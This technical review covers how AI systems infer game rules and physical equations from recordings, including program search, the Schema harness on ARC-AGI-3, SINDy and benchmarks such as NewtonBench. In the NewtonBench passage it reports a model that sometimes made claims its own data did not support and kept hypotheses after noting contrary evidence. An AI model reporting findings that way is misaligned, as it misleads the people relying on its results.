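The door's line should end with "and cell == 4 and lamp". Without the last condition, the program is still right for 177 of the 180 combinations of state and action. The other three are a push in cell 4 with the lamp off and the door closed, one for each value of the counter. The players never do that, so the program will also reproduce every further frame they record, and the search will have no counterexample to correct it with.

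### What a preference for short programs justifies

A program that simply stores the eleven transitions would fit them too. The usual way to choose among programs that fit is to take the shortest. One can express this preference as a probability, by giving a program of $L$ bits a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. *Memento 3* works out what replay then does to the odds between two deterministic programs, $P$ and $P'$, that both reproduce the record $H$:

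$$\frac{p(P \mid H)}{p(P' \mid H)} = \frac{p(P)}{p(P')} = 2^{L(P') - L(P)}$$

Replaying the record eliminates programs that contradict it, but doesn't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. If "and lamp" adds 10 bits to the true corridor program, the false one starts out 1,024 times as probable, and remains so after a thousand hours of film.

There is nevertheless a good reason to prefer short programs, which is that there are few of them. Fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs have at most $L$ bits. If a program is wrong in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of situations, it has at most a $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ chance of fitting $m$ independent examples. The chance that *any* program that bad and that short fits them all is therefore at most

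$$2^{L+1}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For 200 bits, 15,000 examples and an error of 1 per cent, the bound is about one in 90,000. For 2,000 bits, it is far above 1 and guarantees nothing. So a short program that fits a long record is unlikely to fit by luck. Consecutive frames are not independent, however, so a real record provides less evidence than its length suggests. The guarantee also covers only situations drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, so it does not cover a push in the dark.

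A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. *Memento 3* gives the example of a game in which every wall seen so far is in column 7. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well, and which is shorter depends on whether the language has a word for walls. A person or a language model would probably choose the first, because both have learned about walls elsewhere. In a game that people designed, that knowledge is a better guide than length. It might even help with the corridor program, since someone who asks why the designer put a lamp there may suspect that it does something.

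Another option is to keep several programs. *Memento 3* can maintain a set of rulebooks with matching programs and check all of them against the same record. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program search with no neural network, designed to find programs that compress the data. It returns a probability distribution over answers instead of only the best one. A precaution that takes less work is to list, for each rule, the variables that had the same value every time the rule applied. For the corridor's door, that list contains "lamp: always on", so the engineer knows to ask about the lamp next.

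### From Mario videos to language models

The idea of learning a game's code from video is older than today's language models. In 2017 Matthew Guzdial, Boyang Li and Mark Riedl published a system that analyzed video of *Super Mario Bros.* They gave it the game's sprites so it could locate the objects, and it searched for if-then rules that predicted the next frame.

*Inductive logic programming*, a field that took shape around 1990, searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples, given some background facts. Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind built on this work with the Apperception Engine, which searched for a short logical theory to explain a sequence of sensor readings. The theory could include hidden objects. Like the learner in this report, the engine learned only from observation, but its search limited it to small problems.

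WorldCoder (2024) had a language model write the code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the model writes Python functions for the transitions and rewards, after which planning needs only the Python interpreter. Planning then takes little compute, since simulated steps no longer require running a large network. Another system from 2024, by Nicola Dainese and colleagues, wrote its simulators from fixed recordings. PoE-World (2025) replaced the single program with many small ones that each predict part of the next state, and combined their probabilities. This extended the method to some Atari games. As Zeng and colleagues point out, these systems typically received the objects and variables ready-made, so they didn't have to do step 1 themselves.

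### Chance, and rules that rarely apply

Exact replay stops working when the environment involves chance. If the corridor's door jams on one push in ten, a program in which every push works will fail the check, and so will one in which every push fails. A program that lists the recorded jams will pass, but it can't predict the next one. The remedy is to have programs output probabilities and to prefer those that give high probability to what happened.

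This fits the preference for short programs, because probabilities also translate into bits. If 10 of 100 pushes jam, recording the outcomes with a program that gives each push a 0.9 chance of working takes about 47 bits. Memorising the outcomes takes about 51 bits, 7 to store how many pushes jammed and 44 to store which ones, so it has no real advantage.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that combines small probabilistic programs in this way. Its test environment is Crafter-OO, a rewritten version of a survival game in which a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. The system gets one episode of play, with no rewards or goals. A language model plays, with instructions to discover as many of the game's mechanics as possible, because a player that acts at random dies before seeing much.

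A language model then proposes many small *laws* for each recorded transition. A zombie attack, for instance, produces one law for the player's loss of health and another for the zombie's movement. Each law has a precondition, which determines whether it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for the variables it covers. Let $\phi_i(v \mid s, a)$ be the probability that law $i$ gives to the value $v$ of some variable. The model multiplies the predictions of all the laws that apply to that variable, raising each to the power of a weight $\theta_i$:

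$$p(v \mid s, a) \propto \prod_{i\ \text{applies}} \phi_i(v \mid s, a)^{\theta_i}$$

Suppose a zombie can step only left or right, and a single law gives it a 0.8 chance of stepping towards the player. If the law has a weight of 1, the model predicts 0.8. A weight of 2 raises this to 0.94, a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.67, and a weight of 0 lowers it to 0.5, as if the law didn't exist.

OneLife fits only the weights, choosing them to maximise the probability of the recorded transitions. If a law's precondition is false in a transition, the law doesn't appear in the product, so the transition doesn't affect its weight. In the corridor, each push would adjust the door law's weight, but hours of film of players walking about would not. This matters in a game with many mechanics because most laws are inactive at any given moment.

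Khan and colleagues tested the result in 23 scenarios, each designed to test a particular mechanic. They mixed the true next state with impossible ones, such as a state in which the player has made a tool without the materials, and had each model rank them by probability. The baseline used OneLife's play and laws but fitted the weights by PoE-World's method, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the fitting method.

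| Weights | True state ranked first | Mean of 1/rank of the true state | Corrections needed to a predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model, no laws | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| PoE-World's method | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| No fitting | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife beat the baseline in 16 of the 23 scenarios, but over 80 per cent of the time it still failed to rank the true state above all the impossible ones. Fitting the weights improved the ranking but not the accuracy of the predicted states, which came from the laws themselves.

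The model was more useful for comparing plans. In three scenarios, it correctly predicted which of two plans would do better, in simulations that sometimes ran for more than 30 steps. It was less reliable at estimating how much better the plan would do. Making a sword before fighting zombies did twice as much damage per second as fighting immediately, but the model predicted an advantage of only about 20 per cent.

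Two of the design's assumptions would cause problems in other environments. OneLife predicts each variable separately, so if a jam both keeps the door closed and sounds a buzzer, the model will sometimes simulate a buzzer with an open door. Crafter-OO also provides the game's complete state as structured text, with no hidden variables. Fitting the weights also can't correct a law that lacks a precondition if the record never contradicts it, so the corridor's false door law would get a high weight.

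### Schema

Schema gives more of the work to the language model. It is a *harness*, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. Zeng and colleagues leave the model's parameters unchanged and have it write and maintain a program with a fixed interface:

$$P:\ (o_t, a_t, z_t)\ \longmapsto\ (\hat o_{t+1}, z_{t+1})$$

The program $P$ takes the current observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and its own memory $z_t$, then predicts the next observation and updates its memory. The corridor's counter would be stored in $z$. The language model decides what the objects are, what the program needs to store and what the rules might be.

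The harness supplies tools for the rest of the procedure. To *certify* a program, it replays the recorded history and lists every mismatch, with the predicted and actual outcomes side by side. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The program got 138 of 139 transitions right, and all 139 after the agent added a rule about colour.

The agent can then search inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using standard methods or its own code. This uses no actions in the real game. For the level with the key, the search visited 795 distinct states and found a 15-step plan. The goal can also be a situation that would test an uncertain rule.

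When the agent carries out a plan, the harness compares each outcome with the program's prediction. As long as they match, the harness continues the plan without calling the language model. At the first mismatch, it cancels the remaining actions and returns the unexpected transition to the agent as a new counterexample.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal. Each observation is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has up to seven actions. If a person playing for the first time took $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent took $a$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores a quarter. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of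 levels completed.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent with Schema and 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fable 5 could also keep notes and run programs in Claude Code, so what Schema added was the procedure. With Schema, it completed all 183 levels in 57 per cent as many actions as people took. Schema raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 45.4 to 86.1 per cent. *Memento 3*, which also checks a program by exact replay, scored 100.0 per cent on the same games.

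Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested the reduced versions with Opus 4.8 on the ten games that had taken people the most actions.

| Version | Score | Example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% | |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% | A repair improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2% |
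| No search inside the program | 59.2% | With a program that had passed all 252 checks, the agent worked out a route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65 |
| Rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% | The agent kept reconsidering how pieces connect and took 1,219 actions instead of 279 |
| No halt at a mismatch | 52.4% | The agent assumed that refuelling stations were reusable and went on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy |

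With only one model and ten games, the order of the three middle rows means little. Removing the halt hurt performance most, because 58 per cent of that version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. The refuelling stations also illustrate the corridor's problem. The rule "a station refuels you" fits every first visit, and only a second visit reveals the missing condition.

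Code had another advantage in MazeBench, a much larger environment with 256 connected rooms. An agent running GPT-6 Astra in Schema learned early on that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it applied the same rule to a new room and found a 38-step route on which every prediction was correct. By about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept its notes in prose had 6,133 lines of them.

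### Where ARC-AGI-3 stands

The 25 public games have been available since March 2026, so anyone designing a harness can study them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, withholds other games for its own tests. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives that model's results on a semi-private set. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it keeps. With a harness that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it retained its reasoning and could condense long conversations.

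Astra succeeded without Schema's tools, but did something similar on its own. ARC Prize observed it expressing game mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan. It is therefore doubtful that strong models will keep needing a harness that prompts them to write rules down. An engineer who wants to inspect the rules still has reason to ask for a program, because the reasoning that the second harness preserves is opaque to outsiders.

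ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. Nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for a score of 100 per cent. Faisal also gives current scores for commercial models:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
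|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These figures are not comparable with the competition scores. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code and run it without internet access, which rules out commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes one entry, lists the limits as one graphics processor and nine hours. Frieder's agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard within these limits, using an open model. The agents tested their ideas with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together rather than to any single one.

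### DiG-bench, where the rules are the hard part

A good score on ARC-AGI-3 requires finding the rules, but also seeing the objects in a grid and planning efficiently. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate rule-finding with 70 text games. The observations are short strings, most actions are single keystrokes, and exploration isn't penalized as long as the player stays within a step limit. The hidden rules can be odd. In one game lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them.

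Each of the 70 games was solved by at least one person on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models that played all 70, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it the rules in a few plain sentences, with no advice on strategy. Nearly all of that model's difficulty was therefore in finding the rules rather than using them.

General-purpose harnesses didn't help much. Prime Agent, which had scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5, did no better on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench than Opus 5 with a basic harness. Schema did help when Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. At the highest reasoning effort, the model won 19 games with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At medium effort, it won 11 with the basic harness and 19 with Schema, which also cut the number of lives lost from 96 to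 34. The traces show that the agent with Schema more often used extra queries to separate competing explanations before risking a life on an answer.

### What carries over to video and noisy worlds

All of these agents act as well as watch, and Schema's results depend on acting. If Schema is given the false corridor program when the token is in cell 4 and the lamp is off, it will plan a single push, the door will stay closed, and the harness will stop with the counterexample that the film lacks. A learner with only film can imitate part of this by running its program on each new clip before adding the clip to the record, which catches errors about things the players do. *Memento 3* points out that even an agent that acts can keep a wrong program indefinitely if the plans based on it never lead to a situation where its predictions fail.

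The games are also small and mostly deterministic, with observations that a program can match exactly. With video, a system has to turn pixels into objects before it can apply any rule to them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, call this *state grounding* and treat it as a separate problem from discovering the rules. It may be the harder problem. Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. On ARC-AGI-3 itself, which shows the games as coloured grids, the same model scored 0.4 per cent on the semi-private set. Five games are a small sample and the scoring differs, but the gap is very large for rules of the same kind. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* makes the more general point that once a program is verified,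 the remaining error comes from perception and the choice of what to represent.

Errors in perception also undermine the replay check. Suppose the software that tracks objects in a video mislabels something in 1 per cent of frames. Even the true program would then have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of matching 1,000 frames in a row. Allowing mismatches in slightly more than 1 per cent of frames solves that. But if the clips are hundreds of frames long, it can also let through a program with no door rule, because the door opens only once in each clip. OneLife suggests a better approach, scoring each rule on the transitions where it applies. A door rule that fails on nine pushes out of ten then stands out, however many frames of walking surround those pushes.

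Programs can handle some movement that isn't turn-based. *Memento 3* learned the Atari game Pong well enough to write a controller that won 21–0 in each of three test episodes, with no calls to the language model during play. But Pong's ball moves simply. For a robot arm or a sliding block, most of the difficulty is in estimating quantities like mass and friction, and a program with the right structure will still make bad predictions if those numbers are wrong.

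## Fitting the rules as equations

A falling ball or a swinging pendulum changes smoothly, so it is more natural to describe with an equation than with if-then code. The usual form is

$$\dot x = f(x)$$

where $x$ lists the variables that make up the state and $\dot x$ is how fast each one is changing. To recover the rule, one has to find a formula for $f$. One approach starts with a list of possible terms and works out which belong in the formula. Another searches through formulas of any shape.

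### Choosing terms from a list

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced the best-known method of the first kind, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). It relies on the fact that most physical laws have only a few terms. It works like this:

1. Record the state at many moments and estimate $\dot x$ at each one from the change between neighbouring measurements.
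2. Make a library of candidate terms, such as $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and calculate each at every recorded moment. This gives a table $\Theta(X)$ with one column per term.
3. Find the coefficients $\Xi$ that bring $\Theta(X)\,\Xi$ as close as possible to the measured $\dot X$, by ordinary least squares.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a threshold $\lambda$ to zero, then fit the remaining ones again. Repeat until no more terms drop out.
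5. Try several values of $\lambda$ on held-back data, and choose the point beyond which extra terms barely improve the predictions.

Brunton and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations with seven terms in total. The library has 56 candidate terms for each equation, covering all powers and products of the three variables up to fifth order. From a simulated recording, SINDy identified the seven correct terms and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03 per cent.

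SINDy was less successful when the recordings lacked variety. In a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, the wake settles into a steady oscillation. When the data included the approach to that oscillation, SINDy found a law with squared terms, as the physics requires. Without data from the approach, it found a law with cubed terms, which fits the oscillation but not the approach to it.

### A falling body that seems to have no drag

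Suppose a body falls according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 9.8 - 0.5v^2$$

with speed $v$ in metres per second. The second term is air resistance, or drag. It grows until it cancels gravity at the terminal speed, $\sqrt{9.8/0.5} \approx 4.4$. Now suppose that all the recordings stop before $v$ reaches 0.5. Drag never exceeds $0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$, so noise of 0.2 in the measured acceleration can hide it.

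Let the library be $1$, $v$ and $v^2$. With $N$ measurements spread evenly over speeds from 0 to $V$, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the $v^2$ coefficient is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{V^2}\sqrt{\frac{180}{N}}$$

For 20 measurements with noise of 0.2, this gives:

| Top speed (m/s) | Distance fallen | Largest drag (m/s²) | Standard error of the drag coefficient (true value 0.5) |
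|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 cm | 0.125 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5 cm | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23 cm | 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.7 m | 8 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the error is almost five times the true coefficient. A threshold high enough to remove noise of that size also removes the drag term, leaving $dv/dt \approx 9.76$. That law matches the true acceleration to within 0.1 throughout the recordings, so nothing in them looks wrong. But it predicts a speed of 9.8 after one second, when the true speed is 4.3, and it predicts that the speed will grow forever. A low threshold is also risky, because it may keep a drag term with the wrong sign.

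More slow recordings would eventually help, but bringing the error down to 0.1 would take about 11,500 measurements. If the body falls 1.7 metres instead, 20 measurements give a smaller error. With a threshold of 0.3, SINDy will then usually drop the unnecessary $v$ term and keep $v^2$. After the refit, the error is about 0.01 in the drag coefficient and about 0.03 in the terminal speed.

de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, tried something similar with real balls. They dropped golf balls, basketballs, whiffle balls and others about 35 metres from a bridge, filmed them at 15 frames a second and tracked their heights. At that frame rate, an independent error of 1 cm in each height becomes an error of about 5.5 m/s² in the acceleration, more than half of gravity, because calculating acceleration means taking differences twice and dividing by a very short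 time squared. The team therefore smoothed the heights first. Another remedy, which *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes, is to fit an integral form of the equation, which averages over stretches of data.

When the team fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a nonexistent force that depended on height. Requiring all the balls to share the same terms removed it and left a constant and a drag term in $v$. The constant should have been close to 9.8 every time but ranged from 6.7 to 9.8. In 7 of the 20 fits, the drag term had the wrong sign, as if the air were pulling the ball down.

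SINDy also missed a $v^2$ term in simulated drops, even with no noise. The term's coefficient was about 0.1, below the threshold, and lowering the threshold let in false terms. Even with this small coefficient, the term changes the acceleration by 6.4 m/s² at 8 m/s. An engineer can reduce this problem by dividing each column of the library by its typical size before applying the threshold. de Silva and colleagues suggest new experiments in which drag matters more, such as dropping the balls through a denser fluid.

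### Searching for a formula

*Symbolic regression* builds formulas out of variables, numbers and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, so it doesn't need a list of complete terms. In the genetic version, the software tests a population of formulas, alters and recombines the better ones, and repeats. PySR, an open-source tool by Miles Cranmer, works this way and reports the best formula it finds at each level of complexity, so the user can judge whether a longer formula fits enough better to justify the added complexity. AI Feynman (2020), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, tries to break the problem up first. It uses the units of the variables to rule out formulas, and trains a neural network on the data to look for symmetries or parts it can solve separately.

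SINDy is much faster than a search because it only solves a series of regressions, but it can only add up multiples of the terms in its library. If the law contains $\sin(3x)$ and the library has only $\sin x$, no choice of coefficients will reproduce it. A search can find the 3, but it takes more computation and has more chances to fit noise.

According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), SINDy can find the equations if the measurements include the right state variables and the library can express the law. Symbolic regression assumes less about the law's form, but it still needs a table in which the input columns determine the output column. If the output is an acceleration, it has to be estimated from the recording, as with SINDy.

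The falling body shows how a missing variable can mislead both. Suppose the table lists acceleration and distance fallen, $y$, but not speed, and every recording starts from rest. Speed then depends only on distance, and working through the algebra gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 9.8\,e^{-y}$$

This formula is exactly right for every recorded drop, and it is as simple as the true law. But if somebody throws the body downwards at 4.4 m/s, the formula predicts an initial acceleration of 9.8 m/s², while the true value is almost zero. Adding a speed column wouldn't be enough to tell the two formulas apart, because they would still agree on every drop from rest. The recordings also need to include throws. The same correlation between height and speed probably contributed to the false height terms in the bridge experiment.

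### Finding coordinates in video

A video contains pixels, so SINDy and similar tools need a separate step to extract positions and speeds from it, as *EMMA* (2026) points out. If the moving objects are easy to see, tracking software can supply their positions. Otherwise a network can learn suitable coordinates.

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, trained an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder that compress and redraw each frame) together with SINDy. If the encoder turns frame $o$ into coordinates $z$, the loss is

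$$\|o - \text{dec}(z)\|^2 + \lambda_1\|\dot o - \hat{\dot o}\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\dot z - \Theta(z)\,\Xi\|^2 + \lambda_3\|\Xi\|_1$$

The first term makes the coordinates keep enough information to redraw the frame. The third makes the equation predict how the coordinates change, and the second makes that prediction, $\hat{\dot o}$, match the change in the pixels. The last term favours equations with few, small coefficients. The user has to choose the number of coordinates in advance.

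On simulated video of a pendulum, the method found the correct equation, $\ddot z = -\sin z$, in five of ten training runs. On the Lorenz system, observed through 128 measurements, it found a seven-term equation that looked wrong until Champion and colleagues changed the variables and rescaled them. The method needs almost noise-free data.

Nothing had gone wrong there. An equation learned with its own coordinates is never unique, because the decoder can undo any reversible change to them. If the encoder outputs $w = 2v$ for the falling body, the law becomes $dw/dt = 19.6 - 0.25w^2$, with different numbers but identical predictions. The change can also be more drastic. If the encoder outputs $w = \operatorname{artanh}(v/4.43)$, the law for speeds below the terminal speed is

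$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx 2.21$$

Drag has disappeared from the equation, since the encoder and decoder now account for it. A preference for few terms would favour this version over the textbook one. It is fine for prediction, but anyone who reads it to find out whether there is air resistance will get the wrong answer. The way to avoid this is to fix the coordinates from outside, for example with a ruler or an object of known size in the picture.

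### Results on real video

For *IRIS*, Khanbayov, Barhdadi and colleagues (2026) filmed 240 real scenes with eight kinds of motion, including colliding pendulums and a ball hitting a pyramid of cones. They also used an earlier collection, Delfys75, whose 75 videos cover five systems without collisions. The task is easier than discovering a law, because each method picks an equation from a fixed list and then estimates its parameters.

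A video classifier trained on the same kinds of motion picked the right equation for 99.3 per cent of the IRIS videos. Vision-language models without that training reached 65 or 73 per cent, depending on the prompt. These included older models such as GPT-4V, so current ones may do better.

Estimating the physical parameters was harder. Khanbayov and colleagues found that the leading method's code left acceleration out of one update, so training never adjusted them. For a pendulum with a 45 cm string in Delfys75, the method's estimate of the length was off by 95 metres on average. Fixing the code reduced the average error to 3.8 metres in one comparison and 0.35 metres in another, though the smaller error is still more than three quarters of the string's length. In some of the other tests, the original code's estimate of gravity was exactly right only because it started at the correct value,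 9.81, and never changed.

On IRIS, the corrected method's estimates of string length for two colliding pendulums were off by 1.1 to 3.0 metres. Training it to predict several steps ahead had improved its gravity estimates on Delfys75, but on IRIS it raised the error above 100 metres in every setting. The equation may be part of the cause, because it inaccurately treats the collision as a continuous pull between the pendulums.

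Some of the numbers also can't be determined from the motion alone. A pendulum's swing depends on gravity $g$ and length $L$ only through $g/L$, so doubling both leaves the swing unchanged. An object sliding down a slope has a single acceleration, $g(\sin\alpha - \mu\cos\alpha)$, which isn't enough to determine both the angle $\alpha$ and the friction coefficient $\mu$. An engineer has to measure one of them separately.

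### Language models that propose equations

Language models can replace the random changes of genetic search with educated guesses. In systems such as LLM-SR (2025), the model writes a formula as code with blanks for the constants, and a numerical routine fits them to the data. The model then uses the scores of earlier formulas to propose better ones. This resembles the program search described earlier, except that fitting the constants is a separate step.

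These systems are hard to test because the models were trained on textbooks that contain many of the equations. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) reports that on well-known physics equations, the error often fell suddenly instead of gradually, which suggests that the model had memorized the answer. Its 239 problems are designed to prevent this. Some take a known law and solve it for a different variable, such as rewriting the law of gravitation to give distance instead of force. Others add invented but plausible terms to known laws.

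*NewtonBench* (2026) changes the laws of physics. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, in which an agent chooses experiments and has to recover the altered law. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly light models on *NewtonBench*. The best recovered 72.1 per cent of the laws when using a procedure that made it track its hypotheses and the evidence for each. No model recovered more than 17.6 per cent of the hardest laws in the most complex systems. In a quarter of its runs without the procedure, one model made claims that its own data didn't support. In 16 per cent, it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it.

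In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured recall directly by asking 14 models for the formulas in 118 problems from published research, giving them only descriptions of the variables. All the models recalled 11 of the formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. The researchers then added new terms to each published formula and let the models query a simulator that followed the altered law.

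| | Formulas that every model knew | Formulas that no model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the published part | 92% | 61% |
| Recovered the complete altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Remembering the formula thus helped models find only the textbook part of a law. GPT-6 did best, recovering 42 per cent of the complete laws. On an altered version of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the textbook part but none found the new part.

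A second test is closer to learning from recordings, because the models received fixed scientific data and couldn't run experiments. On average, GPT-6's formulas predicted held-back data about as well as the best published ones, and they did better in 59 per cent of the problems whose formula no model knew. But fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one met more of the scientific requirements only 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best fit to nuclear data included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. *EurekaBench* (2026) similarly found that the strongest agents were close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but well behind them in scientific insight.

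When an agent gets stuck, it may need a better idea, or its data may not contain the answer. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) tells these cases apart with a calculation that slightly changes each constant in the proposed equation and records how the predictions change. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, as doubling both $g$ and $L$ does for the pendulum, the data can't determine those constants. The software then checks whether any experiment of the available kind could determine them.

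They applied this to 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of known equations. The planned data could determine the constants in 60. Another system needed an extra starting condition, and no permitted experiment would have been enough for the last, an electrical circuit. In another benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, they also found two simulated worlds where the graders expected a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. All 15 of the models with accurate predictions in those worlds failed the test of explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in the other worlds.

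## Testing whether the true rules were recovered

A model can predict well without having the right rules, partly because little changes from one moment to the next. In the corridor, a model that always predicts "no change" is right about the lamp two times in three, and right about the door at every step of a clip except the one when it opens. Predicting further ahead is usually a harder test, but the result depends on how far ahead the model predicts. The same model is right about the lamp one time in three when it predicts two steps ahead, and never when it predicts three steps ahead, because any three steps contain exactly one flip. It is always right six steps ahead, because the second flip undoes the first.

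If an environment is partly random, prediction errors grow during a rollout even under the true rules, so growing errors don't prove that the inferred rules are wrong. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives the example of a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise. The best possible prediction has a squared error of about 1.0 one step ahead and 5.1 sixteen steps ahead. An error is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the error of a simple baseline, such as predicting no change, and with the lowest error any model could achieve.

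Task reward is also a poor guide, because it measures the whole agent. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests a planner that uses V-JEPA 2 to close a door, following pictures of the intermediate steps. The planner succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with the trained predictor and in 27 with an untrained predictor that had random weights, so the encoder and the pictures were evidently enough. With the newer V-JEPA 2.1 and snow as a disturbance, the trained predictor again succeeded 28 times but the untrained one never did, so the learned dynamics were essential in that case. This control is easy to run and should accompany any claim that a world model made an agent succeed.

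### Telling states apart

One more direct way to test a model comes from a theorem about finite automata that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s. In the smallest automaton that gives the correct results, two histories lead to the same state exactly when every continuation has the same result after both. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* states that if we group all histories this way, the number of groups equals the number of states in that automaton.

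Suppose the corridor's token starts in cell 2 with the lamp off and the counter at 0. "Left, right" and "right, left" both return it to cell 2 with the counter at 2, so a good model should make the same predictions after either. A single push in cell 2 produces the same frame as doing nothing, but it uses up a step and moves the counter to 1. The continuation "right, right, push" then opens the door, whereas without the first push it leaves the door closed. No shorter continuation affects the door differently in these two states, so a test that only checks the door one step ahead can't show whether a model distinguishes them.

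Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test for networks trained on sequences of legal moves in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They prove that a network has recovered the automaton if and only if it always gets the set of legal next moves exactly right. But being nearly always right guarantees very little. In their example, a version of Connect-4, the board has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and the players simply fill it. A model that picks a column at random, without using the moves so far, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

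The test has two parts, and both count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its moves a probability above 1 per cent. The *compression* part takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the continuations the model allows after one are also allowed after the other. The *distinction* part takes histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. It then measures what share of these the model finds (recall) and what share of the differences the model predicts are real (precision).

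One test used taxi routes through Manhattan's street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Current intersection readable from the network | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
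|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models do very well on the older tests, in the second and third columns. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. The detours show why this matters in practice. A model that had learned only efficient routes nearly always failed when random legal turns replaced 10 per cent of its own, while the random-walk model coped. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network trained on championship games did badly on both compression and distinction, while one trained on synthetic games did well on both. This is another example of the coverage problem, since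 expert games include only a small part of what the rules allow.

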